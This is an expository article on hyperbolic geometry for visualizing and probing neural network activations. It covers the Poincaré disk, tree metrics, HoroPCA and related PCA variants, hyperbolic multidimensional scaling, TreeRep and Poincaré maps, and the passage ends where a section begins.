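# Hyperbolic visualization and probing of neural network representations

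## Hyperbolic space and pictures of a network's activations

Hyperbolic visualization draws data in a space of constant negative curvature instead of on a flat plane. Hyperbolic space has far more room at a given distance from a point than flat space does, so a branching hierarchy, such as a taxonomy of animals, fits into two hyperbolic dimensions with little distortion. Researchers have drawn thesauri, evolutionary trees and single-cell measurements this way, and some now draw the activations of neural networks, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Supporters expect hyperbolic tools to reveal hierarchy that the standard flat ones miss. However, a space so well suited to trees may also make data look hierarchical when they are not.

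### Activations, PCA and linear probes

A neural network processes an input in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the activation (or representation) of the input at that layer. In a language model, each token in a prompt (a word or piece of a word) has its own activation at every layer, often with thousands of coordinates. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* that these activations are ordinary vectors. They are usually compared by straight-line distance, as in Euclidean (flat) geometry, but the distances among them may still follow the pattern of a hierarchy.

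People can't see a cloud of points in thousands of dimensions, so researchers use dimensionality reduction, which replaces the many coordinates with two or three that keep as much of the structure as possible. The best-known linear method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on, and keeps the first few. Given a pancake-shaped cloud in three dimensions, PCA recovers the plane of the pancake and drops its thickness. The Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, is a standard hard case, and *Revisiting Hyperbolic t-SNE* (Xia, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft, uses it as an illustration. Points on neighbouring turns of the roll are close together in space but far apart along the sheet, and no linear projection unrolls it.

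A probe has the narrower purpose of testing whether activations carry information about a particular property. The researcher freezes the network, collects activations for inputs where the property is known, and trains a small map to predict it from the activations alone. If the map succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry the information. In a linear probe, the map is a matrix. To probe for word class, for instance, one might fit a matrix with a row for nouns and a row for verbs. The matrix turns each activation into two scores, and the class with the larger score is the prediction. A linear probe can also turn each activation into a point with a few coordinates, and the researcher then measures straight-line distances between the points.

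### Hierarchy as a pattern of distances

In a hierarchy, each item except the root has one parent. For example, the root could be "animal", with "mammal" and "bird" below it, "dog" and "cat" below "mammal", and "eagle" and "owl" below "bird". If every link has length 1, the path from dog to cat has length 2 and the path from dog to eagle has length 4. Distances form a tree metric if they equal the path lengths in some tree, whose links can have any lengths.

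One can test for a tree metric without drawing anything. The four leaves can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of two distances. Pairing dog with cat and eagle with owl gives 2 + 2 = 4, while the other two pairings each give 4 + 4 = 8. In a tree metric, the two largest sums are equal for every four points, as they are here. The four-point delta is half the gap between the two largest sums. For the corners of a flat square with sides of length 1, the sums are 2, 2 and about 2.83, so the delta is about 0.41. Yang and colleagues apply this measure to the Euclidean distances among a prompt's activations. They caution that distances close to a tree metric do not prove that a model stores an explicit tree, which holds for every tool in this field.

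### The Poincaré disk

The most common drawing of hyperbolic space is the Poincaré disk, which compresses the whole infinite hyperbolic plane into the inside of a circle of radius 1. Henri Poincaré made it popular with the image of a world that grows colder towards its edge, where travellers and their rulers shrink alike as they move outwards and so never arrive. The distance between two points x and y of the disk is

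d(x,y) = arcosh(1 + 2|x−y|² / ((1−|x|²)(1−|y|²))),

where |x| is the ordinary distance of x from the centre of the disk and arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. As a point nears the rim, 1−|x|² goes to zero and its distance from everything else grows without limit. The rim therefore lies infinitely far away and is not part of the space. The same formula works in a ball of any dimension, and Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, used that ball to embed the nouns of WordNet, a large taxonomy of English words.

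Putting y at the centre gives the hyperbolic radius r of a point x. The formula reduces to cosh r = (1+|x|²)/(1−|x|²), and solving for |x| gives

|x| = tanh(r/2).

A point at hyperbolic radius r is drawn at distance tanh(r/2) from the centre of the unit disk. A point drawn at distance 0.999 therefore has r = ln(1.999/0.001) ≈ 7.60. On a disk 1,000 pixels wide, that point is half a pixel from the rim, so everything beyond r = 7.60, which is nearly all of the plane, is drawn within that half pixel.

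| Hyperbolic radius r | Drawn distance from centre, tanh(r/2) | Circumference, 2π sinh r | Circumference of a flat circle, 2πr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 22.8 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 171 | 25.1 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 1,267 | 37.7 |
| 8 | 0.9993 | 9,365 | 50.3 |

The disk preserves angles but distorts lengths. A very short line at x has a hyperbolic length of 2/(1−|x|²) times its drawn length, a factor of 2 at the centre and about 1,000 where |x| = 0.999. The shortest paths, or geodesics, are the diameters of the disk and the circular arcs that meet the rim at right angles. The arcs bend towards the centre because lines of the same drawn length have a shorter hyperbolic length there.

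Many methods use the hyperboloid model for calculation, which represents the same space as a curved sheet in one more dimension. *HYDRA* (Keller-Ressel and Nargang, 2019), which presents a method for embedding networks, describes this model. For points with three coordinates, the Lorentz product is x∘y = x₁y₁ − x₂y₂ − x₃y₃. The sheet consists of all points with x∘x = 1 and x₁ > 0, and the distance between two of them is arcosh(x∘y). Dividing the second and third coordinates by 1 + x₁ projects the sheet onto the Poincaré disk and preserves all hyperbolic distances. Because the Lorentz product is linear in each point, the matrix techniques behind PCA can be applied to it.

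Other methods place their points by gradient descent. They start from an initial arrangement, compute how a small movement of each point would change a loss (a number that scores the misfit), move each point slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeat. In the disk, steps of the same drawn length cover far more hyperbolic distance near the rim than at the centre. The optimizer corrects for this by multiplying the ordinary gradient by (1−|x|²)²/4, which gives the Riemannian gradient. This factor is one quarter at the centre and about one millionth at |x| = 0.999.

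*Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (2018) points out that adding a vector to a point's coordinates is not an operation of hyperbolic space. A step should follow a geodesic instead. The exponential map takes a starting point and a vector and returns the end of that geodesic. From the centre, it is exp₀(v) = tanh(|v|) v/|v|. Nickel and Kiela had used a simpler update, adding the rescaled vector directly and moving any point that left the ball back inside.

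The short form of the exponential map is also convenient for sending an ordinary vector into the ball, but it saturates quickly. A vector of length 3.8 already lands at radius 0.999, and for a vector of length 10, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the radius to 1, which is the rim. Activations can easily be longer than that, so any method that applies this formula to them has to shrink them first, and the amount of shrinking determines how far out they land.

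### Why a tree fits

A tree whose root has three children and whose other nodes each have two has 3·2^(ℓ−1) nodes at depth ℓ, or 1,536 at depth 10. If each link has length 1 and the nodes at depth ℓ are placed evenly on a circle of radius ℓ, the tenth circle on a flat sheet has a circumference of about 63. Neighbouring nodes on it are only 0.04 apart, although they may belong to distant branches. In the hyperbolic plane, the tenth circle has a circumference of 2π sinh 10, or roughly 69,000, so neighbouring nodes are about 45 units apart along the circle. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Complex Networks* (Krioukov, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes the general correspondence. The number of nodes in a tree with branching factor b grows as b to the power of the depth, the circumference of a hyperbolic circle grows as e to the power of the radius, and a suitable choice of curvature makes the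 two rates equal.

Embedding a tree requires the right distances as well as enough room. In a tree, the path between two siblings runs through their parent, so its length is the sum of the two links. Flat space cannot reproduce this for even one parent with three children. If each child is 1 from the parent and the children are 2 apart, the parent must be the midpoint of every pair of children, which forces two of the children to coincide. Extra dimensions do not help. *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018) shows how hyperbolic space avoids this problem. For two points at the same radius r in directions at right angles, the direct path on a flat sheet is always 71 per cent as long as the detour through the centre. In the hyperbolic plane it is 76 per cent at r = 1, 93 per cent at r = 5 and 97 per cent at r = 10. The difference in length between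 the two paths levels off at about 0.69 while the distances keep growing, so it shrinks towards zero as a share of the total.

A construction by Rik Sarkar, which De Sa and colleagues extend to higher dimensions, uses this. It puts the root at the centre and spaces the root's children evenly on a circle of hyperbolic radius τ. For each child, it reflects the whole disk so that the child moves to the centre, spaces that child's own children evenly on a circle of the same radius while leaving the parent's direction free, and reflects everything back. These reflections preserve hyperbolic distances, so every link has length exactly τ. Dividing all distances by τ recovers the scale of the original tree, and a larger τ makes the distances between remote nodes more accurate.

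Distortion measures how well an embedding preserves distances. Average distortion is the mean relative error over all pairs of points, ideally 0. Worst-case distortion is the largest stretching of any distance divided by the smallest, ideally 1. For trees, the construction can bring worst-case distortion arbitrarily close to 1 in two dimensions. De Sa and colleagues used it on WordNet's taxonomy and got a mean average precision of 0.989, where 1 would mean that the nearest points to every word are exactly its neighbours in the taxonomy. Nickel and Kiela had earlier trained embeddings by gradient descent and reached 0.87 with 200 hyperbolic dimensions, but only 0.168 with 200 flat ones. All of these WordNet results come from methods that were given the links of a human-written taxonomy, so they show what the space can represent but aren't evidence about what a network's activations contain.

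The low distortion requires high numerical precision, because storing a distance of d takes about d bits. Embedding WordNet took almost 500 bits per number in two dimensions and 32 in ten. Researchers are still studying this trade-off. *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* (van Spengler and Mettes, 2025) represents each coordinate as a sum of several ordinary floating-point numbers so that graphics processors can handle the extra precision.

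Low distortion also makes a drawing harder to read, which matters more for pictures. For the tree above, in which no node has more than three neighbours, the link length that De Sa and colleagues give as sufficient for a worst-case distortion of 1.1 is about 14.2. At that length, the root's children would appear roughly one millionth of the disk's radius from the rim, with the rest of the tree between them and the rim. A readable hyperbolic picture must use much shorter links and accept more distortion, so the theorem about trees does not guarantee its accuracy.

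Not every structure benefits from negative curvature. Miller, Kobourov and Huroyan (2022), in *Browser-based Hyperbolic Visualization of Graphs*, note that cycles and square lattices, which fit well in the flat plane, are noticeably distorted in the hyperbolic plane. Because the hyperbolic plane doesn't suit all data equally well, a good fit there gives some information about the data's structure.

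### A space without a middle

The disk has an obvious centre and the space it depicts has none. Every point of hyperbolic space has the same surroundings as every other, and an isometry, a movement that leaves all distances unchanged, can carry any point to the middle of the drawing. With the points of the disk written as complex numbers, the movement that brings z₀ to the centre is

f(z) = (z − z₀)/(1 − z̄₀z),

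where z̄₀ is the complex conjugate of z₀. Suppose a drawing has the root of a tree at the centre and one of its leaves at 0.9. After the movement the leaf is at the centre and the root at 0.9, and every pairwise distance is what it was.

Tree metrics have the same freedom. In the animal example, we can make "dog" the root without changing the length of any path. A loss that depends only on distances between points therefore cannot determine which point belongs at the centre, so reading hyperbolic radius as depth in a hierarchy requires a separate reason for the choice of centre.

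Miller and colleagues recount that John Lamping and his co-workers built one of the first hyperbolic browsers in 1995. It spread each node's children along an arc and let the user bring any node to the centre, where it appeared large while the rest of the hierarchy stayed in view towards the rim. Tamara Munzner later built a three-dimensional counterpart. Other researchers adapted self-organizing maps to hyperbolic lattices. These maps are grids of cells fitted to data so that similar items land in nearby cells.

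### Three kinds of hyperbolic picture

Those browsers displayed a tree that the user already had. With activations, it is an open question whether there is a tree, so it matters a great deal where the hyperbolic geometry is introduced. Current work uses "hyperbolic visualization" for three situations.

Some networks produce hyperbolic features because their designers trained them to. *H²EM* (2025) describes one built to recognize combinations of attribute and object that were not in its training data. In a picture of 200 of its text embeddings, made with a hyperbolic version of PCA called HoroPCA, parent concepts are nearest the centre, single attributes and objects are further out, and combinations are outermost. The paper attributes this order to a term in the training loss that forces children to adhere to their predefined parents. The picture is therefore good evidence that the training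 worked, but it is no evidence about networks trained without that term.

Even here, projecting to two dimensions can distort the structure that training produced. *RAP* (2026) takes a few WordNet paths below "animal", with leaves such as dog, eagle, salmon and bee, embeds them in hyperbolic space, and compares three ways of projecting the result to a disk. Two of the three visibly shift the points' radii, so words at the same depth no longer lie on the same ring. Because the hierarchy is known in advance, data like these are useful for testing a visualization method before applying it to activations.

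Another approach keeps the activations Euclidean and makes only the picture hyperbolic. Hyperbolic t-SNE, in the basic form that Xia describes, measures the similarity of the inputs in flat space, as ordinary t-SNE does, and uses hyperbolic distance only for the points in the disk. The approach is also used outside neural networks. *Geometric organization of olfactory descriptor data in the Poincaré disk* (2026) fits distances between descriptions of smells into a disk, and interprets only relative positions because the whole arrangement may be rotated or mirrored from one run to the next.

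Fitting a hyperbolic plane to the distances among activations bears most directly on ordinary networks, because neither the network nor the method is given a hierarchy in advance. If the hyperbolic plane reproduces those distances with clearly less distortion than a flat plane does, then the distances are somewhat tree-like. The comparison with a flat plane is necessary because the optimizer will find a place in the disk for any data, so a disk full of points shows only that the optimizer finished.

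The remaining option is to train a map from activations into hyperbolic space, called a hyperbolic probe. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) uses a small two-layer network to map a language model's activations into a 128-dimensional Poincaré ball. One part of the loss orders the activations by entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Another part keeps each activation close to those within five tokens of it in the same solution and away from those of other problems. The training data are the model's solutions to 100 problems, without labels for which are correct.

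Success on new problems would show that the activations contain enough information to recover the ordering. It would not show that they were already arranged hyperbolically, because the map can bend them and the loss specifies the target arrangement. Entropy is a single number, so the target in this example is not a tree. It can rank activations from low to high uncertainty but cannot identify which branch they belong to. Showing that the curvature helps would require training the same small network with a flat output space and finding that it does worse.

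## Hyperbolic versions of PCA and multidimensional scaling

PCA and multidimensional scaling, two of the oldest methods for drawing high-dimensional data in a plane, both have hyperbolic versions. Because PCA works on coordinates, its hyperbolic versions need points that already lie in hyperbolic space. Multidimensional scaling needs only the distances between items, which can come from a graph, gene measurements or the activations of an ordinary network. It is therefore the more direct way to make a hyperbolic picture of ordinary activations.

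### What PCA loses in curved space

Ordinary PCA subtracts the mean, chooses a direction, projects each point orthogonally onto a line in that direction, and measures the variance of the results. Each of these steps relies on flat space. The mean is a sum of vectors divided by their number, and hyperbolic space has no such sum. Averaging coordinates in the Poincaré disk gives a point whose position relative to the data can change when an isometry moves the data. The usual substitute is the Fréchet mean, the point that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the data. Hyperbolic space also has no linear subspaces, so they are replaced by geodesic submanifolds, which contain the shortest path between any two of their points.

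In flat space, PCA finds the subspace that keeps the most variance. This is also the subspace closest to the data, because by Pythagoras' theorem the variance kept and the mean squared distance to the subspace add up to a constant. The theorem fails in hyperbolic space, so the two criteria can select different subspaces. De Sa and colleagues note that PCA has no perfect hyperbolic analogue. Each existing method preserves only some of PCA's properties.

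Tangent PCA is the simplest of these methods. It moves the Fréchet mean to the centre, replaces each point with a flat vector that has the same direction and a length equal to the point's hyperbolic radius, and runs ordinary PCA on these vectors. This flattening preserves distances from the mean but not distances between other points. Two points at radius 5 in directions at right angles are 9.3 apart in the hyperbolic plane but only 7.1 apart as flat vectors, so separate branches move closer together before PCA begins.

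Principal geodesic analysis (PGA) avoids the flattening by searching among the geodesic submanifolds through the mean for the one with the smallest total squared distance to the data. Unlike ordinary PCA, this search can get stuck in a local minimum that is not the best fit. De Sa and colleagues give an example with four points in the disk, at 0.8 to the left and right of the centre and 0.7 above and below it. The total squared distance is 6.0 for the horizontal line and 9.7 for the vertical line, but 11.0 for a line at 45 degrees. An optimizer that starts near the vertical line stays there, because it would have to make the fit worse before it could improve.

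Projection also shrinks distances. Tangent PCA and PGA both project each point onto a subspace through the mean, and PGA uses the nearest point on it. Chami, Gu and colleagues (2021) prove in *HoroPCA* that nearest-point projection shortens any path that stays at least r away from the subspace by a factor of at least cosh r, which is about 10 at r = 3 and 74 at r = 5. Points very far from each other are affected less, because the distance between them can fall by little more than the sum of their distances to the subspace. But points in a small cluster far from the subspace end up almost on top of one another.

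### HoroPCA

HoroPCA replaces the notion of a direction. In the Poincaré ball, a direction is a point p on the rim, called an ideal point, towards which one can travel forever. The coordinate of x in that direction is its Busemann function. Send a traveller from the centre towards p at unit speed, subtract the time travelled from the traveller's distance to x, and take the limit as the time grows. The result is

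B_p(x) = ln(|p − x|² / (1 − |x|²)).

In flat space the same limit gives −x·p, the negative of the ordinary coordinate along p. If p is the right-hand end of the disk's horizontal diameter, B_p is 0 at the centre, −1.10 halfway to p, and 1.10 halfway to the opposite end. The value halfway to p is minus that point's hyperbolic radius.

Points with the same Busemann value form a horosphere, which in the disk is a circle that touches the rim from inside at p. HoroPCA projects a point onto a geodesic ending at p by sliding it along its horosphere to the geodesic. For example, the point halfway from the centre to the top of the disk has a Busemann value of 0.51. HoroPCA slides it to the horizontal diameter, a quarter of the way from the centre to the left-hand end, whereas nearest-point projection would send it to the centre. Sliding leaves the Busemann coordinate unchanged and preserves the distance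 between any two points on the same geodesic ending at p.

For a two-dimensional picture, HoroPCA uses two ideal points and preserves both Busemann coordinates. It chooses the ideal points one at a time, each time maximizing the variance of the projected data. It defines variance as the average squared distance over all pairs of projected points, which doesn't require computing a mean point and in flat space is proportional to the usual variance.

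The two ideal points alone do not determine which surface to project onto, so one also chooses a base point that the surface must contain. Chami and colleagues prove that the distances among the projected points are the same for every base point, and they call the method location-independent for this reason. Ordinary PCA has this property too, since projecting a cloud of points onto either of two parallel planes gives the same picture. PGA lacks it, and when Chami and colleagues added noise to PGA's base point, its distortion on a balanced tree rose from 0.63 to 0.87. Location-independence does not determine where to centre the drawing. In their experiments, Chami and colleagues first move the Fréchet mean to the centre, so hyperbolic radius in their pictures measures distance from the average of the data, which need not be a root.

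### Two measures, two rankings

The main tests use four graphs: a balanced tree (40 nodes), a phylogenetic tree of mosses (344 nodes), a network of related diseases (516 nodes), and a network of computer scientists and their doctoral advisers (1,025 nodes). Chami and colleagues embedded each graph in ten-dimensional hyperbolic space, reduced the result to two dimensions, and measured the average distortion.

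In *Nested Hyperbolic Spaces for Dimensionality Reduction and Hyperbolic NN Design*, Fan, Yang and Vemuri (2021) tested a more flexible method on the same four graphs. In the hyperboloid model, a geodesic submanifold is the intersection of the sheet with a plane through the origin of the surrounding space. Their method also allows planes that miss the origin, so the fitted surface need not be geodesic or contain the mean. It removes one dimension at a time, which gives a nested series of hyperbolic spaces. They evaluated the method by its reconstruction error, the mean squared distance between the original points and their projections.

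| Graph | Distortion: tangent PCA | Distortion: PGA | Distortion: HoroPCA | Reconstruction: tangent PCA | Reconstruction: PGA | Reconstruction: HoroPCA | Reconstruction: nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 5.75 | 4.01 | 7.80 | 3.35 |
| Phylogenetic tree | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 121.19 | 25.93 | 108.62 | 24.11 |
| Diseases | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 21.53 | 9.72 | 26.94 | 9.18 |
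| Doctoral advisers | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 71.67 | 22.98 | 87.99 | 22.68 |

HoroPCA does far better than the other methods on distortion but ranks last in reconstruction on three of the four graphs. Fan and colleagues suggest that it reconstructs poorly because it maximizes variance, which in hyperbolic space is not the same as keeping projections close to the original points. Location-independence doesn't help, because it applies to distances between projected points, and the distance from a point to its projection still depends on where the surface lies. The nested method improves on PGA by only 1 to 7 per cent on the three larger graphs, but by much more on a toy example whose points lie along a curve that misses their mean, where its error is 0.006 and PGA's is 0.164.

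For visualization, distortion seems the more relevant measure, because a reader of a plot compares the points with one another and never sees the originals. HoroPCA has the lowest distortion of these methods, but its reported distortion covers only the reduction from ten dimensions to two. The ten-dimensional embedding of the phylogenetic tree already had a distortion of 0.29 relative to the tree, in addition to the 0.13 from the reduction.

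All four methods require hyperbolic coordinates, so they suit networks trained to produce hyperbolic features. HoroPCA also serves as a first step before CO-SNE, a later method for such features. Ordinary activations would first have to be mapped into hyperbolic space with something like the exponential map. The result depends on how much the activations are shrunk, so low distortion afterwards would be weak evidence about the activations themselves.

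### Scaling from a table of distances

Multidimensional scaling is used to find points whose pairwise distances match the given distances d_ij between items i and j. The hyperbolic version is easiest in the hyperboloid model, where taking the hyperbolic cosine of every distance gives a matrix of Lorentz products and reduces the problem to matrix algebra.

The hydra method of Keller-Ressel and Nargang does this in the following steps.

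1. Choose the number of dimensions, here 2, and a curvature −κ. Form the matrix A with entries cosh(√κ d_ij).
2. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of A. Keep the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and the two with the most negative eigenvalues, and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue's size. Each item now has three coordinates.
3. These points may lie slightly off the sheet. Take each item's angle in the disk from its second and third coordinates and its radius from the first.

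The coordinates from step 2 minimize the strain, the sum of squared differences between the entries of A and the Lorentz products of the points. Keller-Ressel and Nargang prove that this minimum is global. They also prove that hydra recovers the points exactly, up to an isometry, if the distances came from a hyperbolic plane of the chosen curvature.

Suppose we know only the distances between the leaves of the animal tree from the previous section, which are 2 for siblings and 4 for the other pairs. With κ = 1, the matrix A has 1 on the diagonal, cosh 2 = 3.76 for siblings and cosh 4 = 27.31 for the rest. Its eigenvalues are 59.4, −2.8, −2.8 and −49.9. The eigenvector for 59.4 has four equal entries, so all leaves get the same radius. The eigenvector for −49.9 separates the mammals from the birds. The two eigenvectors for −2.8 separate siblings, but a plane allows only one more coordinate.

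If we choose the combination that separates both pairs of siblings equally, hydra places the leaves at hyperbolic radius 2.02, with dog and cat 26 degrees apart on one side of the disk and eagle and owl on the opposite side. The distances are 1.55 between siblings and 4.00 or 4.05 between the other pairs. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, a combination that separates dog from cat but puts eagle and owl at the same point has exactly the same strain. This error contributes little to the strain because the hyperbolic cosine gives long distances far more weight than short ones.

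The h-MDS method of De Sa and colleagues applies PCA to −A and gets the same eigenvectors. It differs in the last step, where it keeps the second and third coordinates and recalculates the first so that the point lies on the sheet. In the example this gives a radius of exactly 2. De Sa and colleagues also explain why the algebra works without a vector mean. Classical scaling in flat space assumes that the points have mean zero. They show that in hyperbolic space the mean can be replaced by the point that minimizes the sum of sinh² of the distances to the data.

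A third approach minimizes the stress, the sum of squared differences between the given distances and those in the picture. No matrix formula gives the minimum, so an optimizer moves the points by gradient descent or a faster related method, and the result depends on the starting positions. Starting from hydra's arrangement of the four leaves, the optimizer brings the sibling distances close to their given values.

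| Method | Siblings (tree distance 2) | Other pairs (tree distance 4) |
|---|---|---|
| hydra, κ = 1 | 1.55 | 4.00 and 4.05 |
| h-MDS, κ = 1 | 1.51 | 3.95 and 4.00 |
| Lowest stress, hyperbolic plane, κ = 1 | 1.99 | 3.95 and 4.05 |
| Lowest stress, flat plane | 1.89 | 3.79 and 4.24 |

No plane of any curvature can reproduce these distances exactly. Eagle and owl would each have to be equally far from dog and cat, so both would lie on the line midway between them. Two points on that line at distance 4 from dog either coincide or lie on opposite sides of the line through dog and cat. Flat three-dimensional space can reproduce the distances between all four leaves exactly, so negative curvature is an advantage in this example only because the drawing has two dimensions.

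### Choosing the curvature, and larger tests

Each of these methods either takes κ as an input or fits it along with the embedding. In the example, raising κ from 1 to 4 reduces the errors of stress minimization on the longer distances from 0.05 to about 0.004. For a perfect tree, the fit can keep improving as κ increases. Multiplying all distances by 2 has the same effect as multiplying κ by 4, so a fitted curvature depends on the units. Activations often differ in length from layer to layer, so their fitted curvatures can be meaningfully compared only after rescaling the distances to a common size.

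Keller-Ressel and Nargang fixed κ at 1 and tested six social, scientific and internet networks with 34 to 11,174 nodes. Hydra ran at least 100 times faster than stress minimization from random positions. Starting the minimization from hydra's result, which they call hydra+, took 30 to 50 per cent less time than starting from random positions and gave lower average stress on every network. On a Facebook network the stress fell by about 40 per cent. Before minimizing stress, hydra+ moves the points halfway towards even spacing around the disk. This adjustment usually lowers stress, but on its own it also narrows the gaps between clusters, so a user who skips the minimization should not infer much from those gaps.

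De Sa and colleagues compared h-MDS with classical flat scaling, taking each method's best result over dimensions from 2 to 200. On the phylogenetic tree, h-MDS had an average distortion of 0.04 and flat scaling 0.75. On a dense co-authorship network of physicists, the figures were 0.53 and 0.55, so curvature gave almost no benefit where the graph was far from a tree. Despite its lower distortion on the phylogenetic tree, h-MDS preserved neighbours less accurately there, with a mean average precision of 0.675 against a perfect 1 for flat scaling. De Sa and colleagues traced the errors to rounding, and a run with 512 bits per number eliminated them.

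In two dimensions h-MDS is also less reliable than HoroPCA. When Chami and colleagues gave it the distances from their ten-dimensional embeddings, its distortion was 0.22 on the balanced tree but 0.74 on the phylogenetic tree and 0.83 on the network of advisers. The four-leaf example suggests that this happens because h-MDS can lose the distances between siblings when it discards eigenvectors.

Scaling also affects what hyperbolic radius means. Hydra computes a point's radius from the leading eigenvector alone, which has large entries for items that are far from most others. In a balanced tree, the leaves are farther from most other items than the root is, so radius increases with depth. In a cloud of activations, an outlier would also be placed near the boundary, even if it didn't belong to any hierarchy.

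### Bayesian scaling

Hydra and h-MDS return a single arrangement and do not indicate how firmly the data support it. *Bayesian Hyperbolic Multidimensional Scaling* (Liu, Lubold et al., 2022) treats each observed distance as a true hyperbolic distance plus random error. It also places a bell-shaped prior on the positions around the centre of the space, which discourages extreme positions that only fit noise. The algorithm starts from hydra+ and samples thousands of arrangements in proportion to their probability given the data and these assumptions. The spread of the samples gives an interval for every distance, including each point's distance from the centre.

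To test the intervals, Liu and colleagues placed 50 or 100 points in a hyperbolic space of two or five dimensions, computed the distances and added errors with a standard deviation of 1, 1.5 or 2. They generated 50 noisy distance tables for each combination. The 95 per cent intervals contained close to 95 per cent of the true distances in every setting, and coverage improved with more points and more dimensions. Estimates of the error size became less accurate as the error grew. In a further 1,000 simulated settings with varying dimension and curvature, the method reproduced the distribution of true distances much better than its Euclidean counterpart. All the simulated points came from the hyperbolic model that the method assumes, so the tests confirm that the algorithm works but don't show how it behaves on data that don't fit that model.

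On real graphs, the Bayesian method fits hardly better than hydra+. For 1,141 mammal terms from WordNet, normalized stress was 0.080 with the Bayesian method, 0.081 with hydra+ and 0.272 with Bayesian scaling in the flat plane. The small improvement over hydra+ is expected, because with many points the observed distances outweigh the prior on positions. With 100 points in two dimensions, the distances contribute about 99 to the expression that determines a point's position, and the prior contributes about 2. The prior therefore regularizes only mildly, and the main benefit of the Bayesian method is the intervals it provides.

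A network of loans among 248 households in an Indian village shows how the intervals are useful. Three households were clearly closest to the centre. For most of the others among the nearest 15, the intervals overlapped so much that Liu and colleagues advise treating them as equally central, whereas someone looking at an ordinary plot would have ranked them. Hydra+ found different central households from one run to the next. The best-fitting κ was 9.6, but Liu and colleagues drew the published picture with κ = 1 to get a better layout.

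For activations, the error term would have to be interpreted differently. A frozen network normally gives the same activation for the same input, up to rounding, so there is little measurement error to model. The term would mostly reflect the mismatch between the distances and a hyperbolic plane, and the intervals would not show how the embedding might change with a different sample of prompts.

### Fitting a tree first

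TreeRep, which Rishi Sonthalia and Anna Gilbert introduced in 2020, fits a tree to the distances and draws it afterwards, whereas the methods so far place points directly. It takes three items and works out where the paths between them would meet in a tree. For dog, cat and eagle, the meeting point lies (2 + 4 − 4)/2 = 1 from dog, 1 from cat and 3 from eagle, which is the position of "mammal". TreeRep adds this junction, sorts the remaining items by the branch they belong to, and repeats the process within each branch. Owl falls on eagle's side, and the next junction is "bird". If the distances form a tree metric, TreeRep recovers the tree exactly. In this example, it links "mammal" directly to "bird" with an edge of length 2 and adds no "animal" node, since the distances among the leaves do not determine a root.

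Sarkar's construction can then draw the tree in the disk with as little distortion as the available precision permits. De Sa and colleagues tested this two-step strategy with an older tree-fitting algorithm. In two dimensions, its distortion on the phylogenetic tree was 0.006, against 0.039 for the best h-MDS result in any dimension. On the network of advisers, which is only close to a tree, h-MDS did better, with 0.149 against 0.286. On the physicists' network, the two-step strategy had a distortion of 0.354, while direct placement by gradient descent reached 0.125.

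Fitting a tree always yields a tree, which is a drawback when exploring activations. For example, cutting one link in a ring of six items produces a tree, but it changes the distance between two neighbours from 1 to 5. The drawing still looks like a hierarchy. Junctions add to this impression because they appear as parents, although no input produced them. The drawing therefore needs to be shown with the distortion between the original distances and the fitted tree. Reporting the distortion between the tree and its drawing is not enough, because it will be small whatever the data.

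### Distances among activations

Hydra, h-MDS, stress minimization, Bayesian scaling and TreeRep all accept Euclidean distances between ordinary activations. They still appear to be rarely used this way, and the tests described here used graphs, simulated points and biological data. The closest parallel is a second application by Liu and colleagues, to 5,372 human tissue samples with more than 22,000 gene measurements each. These samples are long vectors, as activations are, and Liu and colleagues compared them by Euclidean distance. The raw distances were so large that the computation overflowed, so they tried a range of scaling factors and kept the one with the lowest stress. The stress in five hyperbolic dimensions was 0.046, which is a close fit, but it would be evidence of hyperbolic structure only if a five-dimensional Euclidean fit were clearly worse.

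Activations would raise the same difficulty with scale. The average distance after rescaling in the gene study was roughly 15, and the hyperbolic cosine of 15 is over 1.6 million. The number of tokens is also a limit, because all of these methods normally start from the full table of distances, which has 50 million pairs for 10,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues reduced the computation in each sampling step by using all of an item's near neighbours but only a sample of the distant ones. On the WordNet mammals, this halved the running time but raised the stress from 0.080 to 0.085.

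## Poincaré maps: from a neighbour graph to the disk

Multidimensional scaling is designed to reproduce every distance in its table, including the long ones. Long straight-line distances can mislead, as on the Swiss roll, so Poincaré maps use only the short ones. The algorithm links each item to its nearest neighbours, uses these links to calculate how similar distant items are, and then places all items in the Poincaré disk.

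Klimovskaia, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Poincaré maps for analyzing complex hierarchies in single-cell data*. Their data are gene-expression measurements, in which each point is a cell and each coordinate is the activity level of one gene. Immature cells develop into specialized ones along branching paths, so biologists had good reason to expect a tree before the data were mapped to the disk.

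### Building the graph

Nearest neighbours become less informative as the number of coordinates grows. For data with more than 100 coordinates, Klimovskaia and colleagues therefore recommend running PCA first and keeping 50 to 100 components. The algorithm then links items i and j if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours in Euclidean distance, and gives the link the weight

w(i,j) = exp(−|xᵢ−xⱼ|² / (2σ²)).

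Pairs without a link have weight 0. The width σ, usually 1 or 2, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. At σ = 1, a link of length 1 has weight 0.61 and a link of length 3 has weight 0.011.

The resulting graph may have several disconnected pieces, which would leave their positions relative to one another undetermined. The algorithm therefore repeatedly adds the shortest link between any two pieces until the graph is connected. As a result, a single added link can determine where a whole group of cells attaches to the rest.

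The usual values of k are 15, 20 and 30. A small k leaves more disconnected pieces of the graph to join, while a large k can create shortcuts between branches. Klimovskaia and colleagues found that k affected the results significantly and σ only slightly.

### Similarity between remote items

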